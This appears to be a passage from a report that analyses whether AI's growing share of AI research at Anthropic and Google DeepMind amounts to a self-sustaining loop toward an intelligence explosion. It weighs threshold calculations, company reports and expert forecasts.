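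Two assumptions could make the loop look weaker than it is. The first is that r equals 1. The highest estimate of software progress implies an r of 2 when research effort includes computing power. At that value, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and Anthropic's fourfold gain, taken at face value, would pass it. The more cautious figures in the last column would still fall well short.

The other is that each ECI point had the same effect throughout. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points brought no gain and the last 8 brought all of it. The average would still be 9%, but the figure for the last 8 would be 17%, already above the threshold. Their calculation is therefore stronger evidence against a self-sustaining loop over the whole period than against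 one by the end of it.

A company could measure the recent effect directly by randomly assigning its research teams either the newest model or the previous one and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. It would need to last long enough for the teams to learn how to use the model they were assigned.

### Newer figures from Anthropic

Since May 2026, AI has taken over much more of the work of AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The paper, whose authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, concludes that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

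If AI did 26% of the work at no cost and people moved to the other 74%, research output would rise to 1.35 times what people could do alone, assuming that more work on one task could not make up for less on another. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it could rise to at most 2.2 times. These figures leave out the help that AI gives people with the remaining tasks, so they don't refute the fourfold estimate, but they suggest that full automation of some tasks had not yet transformed the pace of research.

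The speed of the change matters more than the level. AI's share rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and automating a further share of tasks helps more as fewer remain. By the same formula, raising AI's share from 26% to 75% would lift the ceiling from 2.2 times to about 35 times what people could do alone. The trend may not continue, because the first quarter may contain the easiest tasks, and AI researchers would also need enough computing power for experiments.

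Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.8. If r is 1, that improvement would have to multiply research effort by another factor of twelve for the loop to have sustained itself between the two models. No company has reported an increase close to that.

### Conflicting accounts of the speed-up

Google has given two rather different accounts of its own progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model which found no significant speed-up in AI research as a whole. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarizes the evidence:

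- Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, who described people as still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.
- AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The share that agents handled entirely had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

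The 30% increase in the index was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no speed-up and also with one of 30% or more. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. This explanation is plausible, but the index measures only results, so it can't separate the effect of extra chips from that of AI's help.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, credited advances in recursive self-improvement for faster releases and performance gains. He did not quantify the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar remark in October.

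Both accounts may be true. AI could help with every new model and still not raise the overall pace enough for the index to detect. The effect could also have grown between October and November, since the company released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But the safety report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it gives numbers and a method and the interview gives neither. One weakness of the report is that a company has an interest in finding a low risk in a model it is about to release.

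What Google DeepMind's researchers ask for may be a better sign of change. Vihan Jain, who leads the company's work on self-improving AI, wrote that the self-improvement loop speeds up when a team working on later stages of training asks for access to Argon instead of chips. If teams regularly made that choice, it would suggest that they had come to value running AI researchers more than running more experiments, but Jain's remark doesn't show how common the choice is.

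Outside forecasters disagree too. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's finding, since companies may differ. It is also compatible with the work of Cunningham and colleagues, since AI can make research considerably faster without the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

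Earlier forecasts show how much opinion has moved, although they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. By October, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed by the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. They know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but METR's experiment showed that people who work with AI every day can be wrong about how much it speeds them up.
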